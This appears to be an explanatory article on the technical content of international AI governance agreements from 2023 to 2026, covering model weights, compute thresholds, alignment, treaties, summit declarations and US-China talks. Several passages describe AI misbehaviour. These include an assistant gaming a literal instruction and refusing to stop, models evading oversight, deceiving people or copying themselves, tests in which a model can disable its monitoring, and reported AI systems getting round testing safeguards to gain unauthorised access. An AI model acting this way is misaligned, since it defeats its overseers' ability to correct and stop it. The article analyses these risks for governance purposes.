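# Technical content of international AI governance agreements: parameter controls, compute and alignment

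## The forums, the kinds of agreement and the technical terms

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are the texts and standing arrangements through which governments try to shape how states and companies build and use AI systems. They include treaties, summit statements, codes of conduct for companies and regular talks between two governments. Most of them set broad aims such as safety, fairness and respect for human rights. Far fewer contain technical requirements, such as a limit on a model's size, a rule on who may hold a copy of it, a cap on the computing power behind it, or a test that a system must pass before release.

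### How training produces parameters

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as a list of numbers, combines them with its own numbers, called parameters, and produces a result. For a chatbot, the result is the probability of each possible next piece of text. Training determines the parameters, so engineers don't enter them by hand.

A toy model with one parameter shows the method. Suppose it predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance in kilometres by a parameter *w*, which starts at 1. The training data contain a 4-kilometre ride that cost 12 euros. The model predicts 4 euros, which is 8 too low, and the squared error (a common measure) is 64. Calculus gives the slope of that error as *w* changes: −2 × 8 × 4 = −64. The minus sign means that a higher *w* would lower the error, so the training program moves *w* up by a small fraction of the slope, here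 one hundredth, from 1 to 1.64. The next prediction is 6.56 euros, still wrong but closer. After enough steps *w* settles near 3. In general form, with *L* for the error and *η* for the step size:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Developers train large language models in essentially the same way, but they adjust billions of parameters at once, use enormous quantities of text, and have the model predict what comes next in the text instead of a taxi fare. They then train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its answers, which adjusts the same parameters again.

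Training produces a file of numbers that engineers usually call weights. Policy texts use "weights" and "parameters" more or less interchangeably. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has all the weights and the chips to run the model can use it, copy it and modify it through further training without the developer's consent or knowledge. Some developers let anyone download the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the file on their own servers and sell access, so customers can send questions but never receive the weights.

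"Parameter controls" can therefore mean either rules triggered by a model's size or restrictions on who may receive or publish its weights. Under a size rule, a developer whose model exceeds some limit must, for example, notify a regulator or run safety tests. This kind of rule applies to the developer during or before training, and can apply even if the developer never shares the model. A transfer rule might require a company to get a government licence before sending the weights abroad. It applies when somebody copies the file, and may cover a fairly small model if that model can do something dangerous. Breaches of a transfer rule can be harder to fix, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, while a developer who skipped required tests can still run them later.

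### Compute as hardware and as a quantity

Compute, short for computing power, also has two meanings. It can refer to hardware (specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them) or to an amount of calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals.

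Some rough arithmetic connects the two. Take a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Ten thousand such chips running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) could perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so if the developer gets 40% of the theoretical maximum out of them, the training run comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁵. (FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works, while total FLOP measures how much work went into a model. The abbreviations look almost alike, and confusing them can make nonsense of a rule.)

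A limit on hardware and a limit on FLOP constrain different activities. A state can count chips, buy them, or refuse to sell them, and a cap on chips restricts everything a country does with AI, including running existing models. A training-compute threshold is a total of training FLOP above which a legal duty applies. It applies only to the training of a particular model, and the evidence for the total is in the developer's records. When politicians speak of compute sovereignty, they mean a state's ability to obtain and control the hardware that supplies its computing power.

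### Alignment

Alignment is how far a system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. Suppose someone gives an AI assistant access to a mailbox and asks it to reduce the number of unread messages to zero. The assistant marks all 900 messages as read, which leaves the user, who wanted the urgent ones answered, worse off than before. The assistant was able to open and sort the mail, but it followed the literal instruction instead of doing what the user intended.

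Training can produce the same gap on a larger scale, because the training program adjusts the parameters to raise a score that is only a proxy for what the developer wants. If the people who rate answers tend to prefer confident ones, the model will gradually learn to sound confident whether or not it is right. The more serious worry is loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. In the mailbox example, the assistant would carry on after the user told it to stop, and the user would be unable to block its access.

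Alignment is harder to write into an agreement than parameters or compute. Engineers can count parameters and add up FLOP, but alignment has no agreed unit, and nobody can yet measure it from a model's weights. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) quotes an expert panel convened by the British government on how little developers understand about how their general-purpose models work, which makes problems in behaviour harder to predict and explain. Evidence of alignment has to come mainly from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A good result leaves some doubt about situations the test did not cover. That doubt matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time, because they have the least history of use.

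### Where governments meet

No single body is responsible for these questions. The literature review *International AI Institutions* distinguishes formal organisations, which rest on a founding document (the World Health Organization is one), from informal groupings such as the G7. Informal groupings often move faster because their members already agree on much. Kerry and colleagues likewise argue that cooperation can go deepest among like-minded allies, and that including more countries in a forum reduces the common ground.

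| Forum | Who takes part | Legal force | Mandate on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 mostly high-income countries; others may adopt its AI principles | Recommendation, not binding | Common principles, definitions, policy data |
| G7 | Seven large democracies, with the EU | Political commitments; voluntary code for companies | Shared positions and guidance for AI developers |
| AI summits (from 2023) | Governments, companies and researchers whom the host invites | Political declarations | Set by each host |
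| Council of Europe | 46 European states; its AI convention is open to others | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it once it is in force | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states, with companies and civil society | None; a discussion | Exchange of practice, outside the military field |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | None; advisory | Yearly assessment of the evidence |
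| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 signatories by November 2026, among them China and Russia | Treaty that founds an organisation | Cooperation, development and governance |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Government bodies that test advanced models | None; technical cooperation | Shared testing methods and research |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Announced understandings | Incident alerts, exchange on testing |

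The UN Dialogue is the widest of these forums. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva in July 2026, and the next will be in New York in May 2027. The resolution that set up both the Dialogue and the Panel, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), confines them to the non-military domain, which leaves out much of what worries rival states most about each other's AI. The Panel's main product is one annual summary report that is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The Panel may therefore report that large models carry some risk, but it does not tell governments what limit to set.

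AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among WAICO's original signatories, alongside Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. *Waico*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, points out that this first group included no G7 or EU member. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so American and Chinese officials can discuss AI with each other mainly at the summits, at the UN and in direct talks. The direct talks are recent. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents in September 2026.

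None of the nine can inspect a data centre or halt a training run. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever have all called for something closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Kerry and colleagues think such centralisation is premature and prefer a "network of networks", because the technology changes quickly and many overlapping efforts can survive the failure of any one of them. Their argument is persuasive for research and standards, where duplication does little harm, but less so for a limit that rivals must trust each other to keep, because any number of voluntary forums can exist without any of them having the right to inspect a rival's data centre.

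### Treaties, declarations, codes and dialogues

A treaty creates obligations under international law in stages. Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, as CADE reports in *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Signing a treaty of this kind normally signals an intention to join, and a state takes on the full obligations by ratifying it, which means confirming its consent after any approval its own law requires. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman then said that China was the first country to ratify and that there were 38 founding members, as La Verità reports in *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

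The last stage is entry into force, which usually requires a set number of ratifications. The Russian business site Klerk.ru, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, gives 26 November 2026 as the date of entry into force for the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization. But it gives the same date for the Russian government decree accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to the decree.

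A treaty can be binding and still demand little of its members. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO's purpose as steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and Klerk.ru lists the practical work as exchanging technology and experience, coordinating national strategies and launching joint projects. A member could do all of this without limiting the size of the models its companies train.

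A political declaration is a text that governments endorse without taking on legal obligations. A government that ignores one may damage its reputation, but no court or treaty body will hold it in breach. Declarations appeal to governments partly because they are quick to agree and need no vote in a parliament. *International AI Institutions* also notes a trend in US policy towards non-binding agreements in place of treaties. Voluntary codes are also non-binding, but they are usually written for companies. The G7's code, for example, lists practices for organisations that develop advanced AI, and each company decides whether to follow them. *International AI Institutions* argues that such norms can still carry force and win adoption, although they are less strictly specified and less enforceable than hard law.

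A dialogue gives the parties contact and information, and it need not produce a written text. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the talks with China to cover best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) in The Straits Times. Exchanging practices does not oblige either side to adopt the other's.

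### Four questions for reading a text

The legal label settles whether a text binds anyone. To find out what it requires technically, a reader can ask four further questions. Does it name the issue? Does it define it? Does it set a number or a test? Does it provide a way to check? An invented clause between two states can show the difference each one makes. Here is a first draft:

> The Parties will cooperate to promote safe and beneficial artificial intelligence.

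Large models do not appear in it. The Parties could satisfy it with a conference on AI in farming. A second draft names the issue:

> The Parties recognise that very large AI models may create serious risks, and will cooperate to reduce them.

This at least puts the subject on the agenda, but each Party can decide for itself which models are "very large", and may conclude that it has none. The third draft adds a definition and a duty:

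> "Very large model" means a general-purpose AI model whose training, including later training by the same developer, used an exceptional amount of computation. Each Party will require developers to test such models before release.

The definition settles that size means training compute and not the number of parameters, and it closes an obvious loophole by counting later training. Two honest officials could still disagree about "exceptional". The fourth draft removes the word:

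> "Very large model" means a general-purpose AI model whose training, including later training by the same developer, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Each Party will require the developer to report test results to its national authority at least 30 days before release.

Now the clause is a measurable commitment: an outsider with access to the facts could say whether a Party had kept it. (The figures are as invented as the clause.) For alignment, where no unit exists, an agreed test would have to do the same job, for instance that a model must stop when told to in at least 999 of 1,000 trials. But the outsider does not have access to the facts, and the fifth draft tries to supply it:

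> Each Party will give the other a register of all data centres with more than 10,000 AI chips. Inspectors from the other Party may visit any registered site twice a year and compare its usage records with the reported training runs.

This is verification, the way one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. A Party could still evade this draft by leaving a site off the register or falsifying the records, and a developer could evade it by splitting a training run among several smaller centres. The draft's legal force would also depend on the kind of agreement the two states put it in. If it were in a political declaration, either state could turn the inspectors away without breaking international law. The first draft would be binding in a treaty, but it would still be hard to think of anything a Party could do to violate it.

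## What summit declarations, UN texts and treaties say about models, compute and alignment

In the main multilateral texts of 2023 to 2026, governments never set a parameter count, a limit on total training FLOP or a pass mark for a safety test. The texts differ in whether they mention models, compute or alignment at all. At the first two summits, governments worried that people might fail to control AI models. They then turned to access to the technology, and returned to control in the autumn of 2026, after AI systems had broken into real computer networks.

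### Bletchley and Seoul: frontier models and human intent

The summit series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration deals mainly with "frontier AI", which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". This definition doesn't refer to parameters or training compute, and the word "today" makes it ambiguous. If "today" means November 2023, many models now qualify, including small ones. If it means the current date, only a few models qualify at any time, and a model can stop qualifying without becoming any safer. This ambiguity matters little in a political declaration, but legislators would have to resolve it before using the definition in a law.

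Shortly afterwards, the signatories write that substantial risks may arise from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They therefore accept that a model could do serious harm without anybody wanting it to. But the phrase doesn't specify whose intent counts. A developer, a paying customer and the public can want quite different things from the same system, so a test of alignment has to start by choosing one of them.

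The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop policies that may differ from country to country, and to meet again. They asked frontier developers for safety testing and more transparency, but set no limit on compute.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement, which ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued in May 2024, is more detailed than the Bletchley Declaration. It describes a model evading human oversight by getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission, and it uses the word "misalignment". An evaluator can test for these behaviours, for instance by giving a model a task and an opportunity to switch off its monitoring software, then counting how often it does so. This makes the Seoul wording more useful than Bletchley's, although the ministers did not agree on any such experiment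 or on how many failures would be too many.

In the Seoul statement, ministers set out an ambition to identify thresholds at which the risks of a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, with proposals to follow before the next summit, in France. That summit did not produce an agreed threshold. China took part in the Seoul meetings but did not endorse the ministerial statement. Where the ministers mention AI chips, they encourage companies to use ones that need less electricity.

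### Two codes for companies

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, made the most demanding promise of the summit series when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. A few more joined later. Each signatory promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a model's severe risks intolerable, and not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

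A promise to stop is unusual in this field, but each company sets its own threshold. One developer might set it at a model that gives useful advice to a trained biologist working on a weapon, and another at a model that could guide a complete amateur through the whole process. The second developer could then release models that the first had promised not to build, and both would be keeping the commitment. Outsiders could check whether a company had published its framework by the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025, but they could not check whether an unreleased model had crossed the threshold.

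The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights with cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. This is a narrow control on the transfer of parameters. It is meant to prevent theft, and a company can still publish its weights for anyone to download without breaching it.

The G7 had published a similar code, the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, in October 2023, two days before Bletchley. It lists eleven actions for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including testing before and after release and securing model weights. The risks it lists for developers to look for include models that copy themselves or train other models, which is close to what the Seoul ministers later described. The code sets no numerical thresholds. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they apply the code, so readers can compare companies'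 claims, but nobody inspects the companies to check that the answers are true.

### Paris and New Delhi: access to AI

The Paris statement of February 2025 shifts the emphasis to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, a phrase in its title. The signatories praise the earlier summits for their work on safety and "note" the voluntary commitments made there, but add nothing on frontier models or alignment. They list compute, along with data, talent and finance, among the things that a new initiative on public-interest AI should help countries obtain.

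According to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*, 61 countries signed the Paris summit's declaration on artificial intelligence, including China, India and Germany. The United States and Britain refused, apparently for opposite reasons. US Vice-President J. D. Vance warned at the summit against regulation that might hold the technology back. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions of national security. Britain's objection suggests that weakening a text does not guarantee more signatures.

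New Delhi followed in February 2026. It was the fourth summit in the series and the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, points out. The version that Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) reproduces carries the names of 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine are all on the list. (Other counts differ because endorsements kept arriving: Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) gives 86 countries at publication, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91 countries and organisations.)

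The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "risk", "safety" or "model". On the security of AI systems, the signatories recognise the importance of industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks". Almost any government or company could claim to be doing this already, which helps explain how so many rivals could agree. Dawn reports that critics found the text too generic to protect the public.

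The provisions on compute are in a passage headed "Democratizing AI Resources", where the signatories recognise the importance of making AI resources affordable and accessible to all countries. They never use the word "compute" or define "AI resources", but the term presumably covers chips and data centres, since the passage begins with digital infrastructure and connectivity. They then "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding. In diplomatic language, taking note of a document means acknowledging it without endorsing it. In a separate passage on science, the signatories refer to removing barriers to AI research infrastructure and take note of a network through which research institutions could pool their capabilities.

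Suppose a small country with no chips of its own relies on the declaration to ask a richer signatory for 1,000 chips, or for a month's use of a data centre. The declaration sets no amount, price or date, and names no office to apply to. The richer country could decline on the grounds that it had only taken note of the Charter. The declaration puts access to compute on the agenda of 87 countries, which may help later negotiators, but it does not itself provide any compute.

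### The United Nations: capacity first

UN texts start from the problem that most countries had no part in earlier AI governance initiatives. A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries belonged to none of the significant initiatives and only seven, all developed, belonged to all of them, according to Global Issues' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025). The remaining 68 of the UN's 193 members belonged to some but not all.

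UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) traces the UN's scientific panel and yearly dialogue to the Compact. In the Compact, members call for partnerships to increase access to open AI models, open training data and compute, mainly for developing countries. This passage treats open models as something to spread, which will make governments somewhat uneasy if they consider publishing weights dangerous. On control, the Compact refers to human oversight of AI systems, which is an older and broader idea than alignment and can exist even when the overseer understands none of the decisions they approve.

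The General Assembly turned the two proposals into working bodies in resolution 79/325, adopted in August 2025. The resolution lists subjects for the Dialogue to discuss, including safe, secure and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity, human oversight, and open-source software and open models, but it places no duty on states that develop or host large models. The organisers then sorted the subjects into four clusters, whose full titles appear in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. They paired safety with "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", meaning whether one country's rules can work alongside another's, and put human oversight in the cluster on human rights.

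This arrangement left little room for technical bargaining when the Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The recording of the safety session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, lasts just under three hours. If each of the 163 national delegations had spoken, each would have had about a minute, which is enough time to state a position but not to negotiate a threshold.

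The result of the meeting was a summary by its two co-chairs, who list four areas of "emerging convergence", set out in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

1. AI holds promise for sustainable development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Persistent divides in infrastructure, connectivity, computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
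3. Governments and others must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Computing power appears in the second item as something many countries lack. None of the four items refers to frontier models, alignment or loss of control. The summary has less standing than a declaration because it records what the co-chairs believe they heard, and no government has signed it. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) adds that the full document records calls for more investment in computing power. Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI partly for this purpose, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance*.

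The preparations help to explain the order of the co-chairs' list. Governments, companies, civil society and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultation, according to the United Nations (2026). Governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs' list is closer to the governments' order, which isn't surprising because governments are the members of the UN.

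A government might rank things this way because most countries have no company that trains frontier models. A rule for such companies would give their officials nothing to enforce at home, whereas chips, training courses and data would be useful immediately. People who write to the UN about AI without being asked by a ministry are also self-selected, and those who worry about safety have a strong motive to write. The difference in rankings therefore doesn't show that governments think frontier models are safe. Building capacity can also support safety, because a country needs some computing power and skilled staff of its own before it can test anybody's model.

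### Two treaties

States have concluded two treaties that deal with AI in general, and neither regulates the training of large models.

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its definition of an AI system, which is close to the OECD's, covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This includes systems of any size, from a spam filter to a frontier model. Each party must maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. These duties are legally binding, unlike the commitments in the summit declarations, but they concern how people use a system and how it affects people's rights.

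Three features limit what the convention's duties could mean for frontier developers. First, the convention exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. This exemption would normally cover a training run of any size, on any number of chips. Second, for private companies not acting for a public authority, each party may choose between applying the convention's obligations directly and taking "other appropriate measures". Third, the only regular check is the parties' reports about themselves, the first due within two years of joining.

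The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law, wrote in late August 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified. If he is right, five signatories would have had to ratify within days of his writing for the convention to be in force at the start of December.

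WAICO's founding agreement can enter into force more easily, since Article 15 requires just three ratifications. China was the first to ratify, in November 2026. Magliveras goes through the text article by article. Article 2 lists four purposes: making AI available to all with a human-centred approach, expanding cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, narrowing the divide in access, and addressing risks collectively while promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI. The functions in Article 3 include a platform to match supply and demand between members, joint work on an open-source ecosystem, and efforts to "align and coordinate" national strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

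WAICO's members want to align their policies with one another. The organisation's purposes and functions do not include keeping a model's behaviour in line with anyone's intent, or placing any limit on models. They do not mention compute by name either, although a platform that matches supply with demand could presumably connect a country that needs computing power with one that sells it. The commitment to open source matters more in practice. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models, and an organisation whose members have agreed to build an open-source ecosystem together is unlikely to restrict the release of weights.

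WAICO may be able to write technical rules later. Magliveras thinks that it could produce legally binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty. That may be too hopeful, because the functions he lists are coordinating, promoting and sharing, and states do not usually accept new legal duties from a mandate worded that way. WAICO's Council decides by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, one fewer than China counted in November. If all 37 ratify, a quorum would be 25, and as few as 17 votes could carry a decision. Standards can also spread without being binding. SESEC notes that most member states have limited technical capabilities of their own, and leaves open whether the organisation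 will be pluralist or will lead them to adopt Chinese standards in practice.

Like the UN Dialogue, both treaties leave out military uses of AI. Governments discuss those in separate forums, such as the military AI summits tracked by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

### Autumn 2026: human control returns

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, Finland and Norway published a one-page statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The statement refers to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Its central sentence is "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control."

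The leaders ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when models cross "capability thresholds".

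This is the first text in the series in which heads of government raise the fourth question, how anyone would check, but it only makes requests. The word "mandatory" is odd in a sentence addressed to companies, because only a government can make a test compulsory, and the signatories do not say that they will. Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* calls the statement an appeal for binding measures, which fairly describes what the signatories hope for. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement does not specify the thresholds, create an agency or set up a compulsory testing regime.

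A capability threshold would cover dangerous small models that a size limit would miss. But somebody has to choose the capability, build the test and decide who runs it. A threshold of "can break into a well-defended network without help" would require agreement on the network, the number of attempts and the success rate. Two laboratories that gave the same model different tools could get very different results. The statement leaves all of this to the institution it calls on others to explore.

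The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch, and Lianhe Zaobao adds that Japan and India were also missing. The day after the statement appeared, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Canada signed, but when reporters asked its AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether it was taking a leading role internationally, he pointed to domestic legislation (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed the statement two months after joining WAICO's founding agreement, so some governments evidently see no contradiction between Chinese-led cooperation and a call for checks on frontier models.

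A smaller group went further in Paris. President Macron convened a meeting there on 9 November to follow up on the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, where political leaders had met the heads of AI companies, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports. The Paris meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which is separate from the Paris summit statement of 2025. Six governments signed on the day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had signed the September statement. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, also signed, as did four civil-society groups. Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers are missing from the list in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

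The Paris Call comes closest to treating alignment as a technical matter. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework should cover misuse, particularly for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The signatories also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format in a public repository.

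ABC Color lists further commitments. Developers promise to tell the public about the known capabilities, limits and risks of their models, make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate them, and set up mechanisms to interrupt a model's operation. Governments intend to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable when large-scale harm crosses a border. The signatories will also strengthen early warning of serious incidents, including possible losses of control.

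An outsider could test some of the promises. In a year, it will be easy to check whether the repository exists and whether its results follow one format, although the companies and governments can presumably decide for themselves which findings are too sensitive to include. Other promises require less than they seem to. The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, but where those authorities have established or recognised none, this requires nothing specific of developers. The duty to have a mechanism for interrupting a model would also mean much more if it included a test, such as how quickly the mechanism must work and whether it must work when the model is running on a customer's own servers. It is hard to see how the developer of an open-weight model could have such a mechanism at all.

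The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain and Japan took part in the meeting and the US Treasury secretary attended, but none of the three countries is among the first signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could follow different approaches to overseeing models. Britain said it would give AI a prominent place in its 2027 G20 presidency. The Paris Call and the September statement both remain open to new signatures.

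### How the priorities compare

Texts with more signatories tend to contain less technical detail. The New Delhi declaration, signed by 87 countries, doesn't mention risk, while six governments promised common tests for misalignment in the Paris Call. The Bletchley Declaration is an exception, since the United States and China both signed its sentence on alignment in 2023, when the warning was new and required nothing of them. Governments may find it harder to name a danger once someone has proposed acting on it.

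*Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a policy paper from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, analyses 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. It concludes that governments should stop seeking comprehensive agreement on broad principles and instead cooperate in specific domains, where practical achievements can make further steps possible.

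The declarations and treaties above support part of the study's argument. Broad principles are fairly easy to agree on, but agreement on them has so far led to few practical duties, which is a good reason to try something narrower. The study's optimism about specific domains needs more caution. The UN and the WTO include both rivals and allies, but the OECD's members are mostly rich countries with similar institutions, and NATO is a military alliance. What works among OECD or NATO members may not work between the United States and China. States also give up more by cooperating in some domains than in others. A state gives up relatively little by sharing incident reports or a testing method, but a limit on models or compute would hold back its own companies and only makes sense if rivals accept it too. The study's argument is therefore stronger for evaluation methods, where the Paris Call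 is already an example, than for the other two issues.

The table shows how far each text addresses the four questions. "Named" means the text mentions the issue, "defined" means it specifies what the term covers, and "measured" means it gives a number or a test. No text reaches the fourth level, which would give outsiders a way to check a technical limit. The table also marks where a text names an issue for a purpose other than control, such as wider access.

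| Text | Controls on models | Compute | Alignment and human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (2023) | Named; includes protection of weights | Absent | Named, through models that copy themselves |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Frontier AI defined, by capability; no limit | Absent | Named |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | Named; thresholds planned | Named, for energy use | Defined, by examples |
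| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Measured, by each company's own thresholds | Absent | Absent by name |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Absent; all AI systems treated alike | Absent | Human oversight only |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | Absent; favours open models | Named, for access | Human oversight only |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | Absent | Named, for access | Absent |
| Resolution 79/325 (2025) and Geneva summary (2026) | Absent; open models a topic for discussion | Named, for access | Human oversight only |
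| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Absent | Implied by "AI resources" | Absent |
| WAICO agreement (2026) | Absent; favours open source | Implied by access to technology | Absent; general reference to safe AI |
| Call for control (September 2026) | Named; capability thresholds proposed | Absent | Named |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Named; common evaluations promised | Absent | Named; common evaluations promised |

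## What the United States and China negotiate with each other

The United States and China are home to most of the companies that train frontier models, so a limit that either country rejected would not cover many of the most capable systems. Their direct talks on AI began in 2024. By the start of December 2026, the talks had led to a statement on nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue, a plan for a channel to report AI incidents, and an unwritten understanding on military decisions. None of these restricts what either country's companies may build.

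### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised what they regarded as China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their access to technology. The two sides issued no joint statement.

That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's written account. The statement is fairly clear because it covers a single decision, but it doesn't cover the systems that inform that decision. Early-warning software could still report nonexistent missiles to a president who has ten minutes to respond. The United States also had little to change, because its 2022 nuclear policy already required a human "in the loop".

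Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026 raised larger expectations. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists hosted at Stanford University, lists supply chains, export controls and AI safety among the subjects people expected the leaders to discuss. It calls the promise of the new dialogue channels uncertain. Fudan University (2026) was more positive, and credited the meeting with helping to move AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

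By July, the next summit was expected to cover the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property, according to Asia Times (2026). Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a memo by Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Officials who believe this will be reluctant to discuss how their most advanced models work, even to make them safer.

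### The two texts of September 2026

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The table compares the wording of the American list, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), with that of the Chinese list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

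| Point | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
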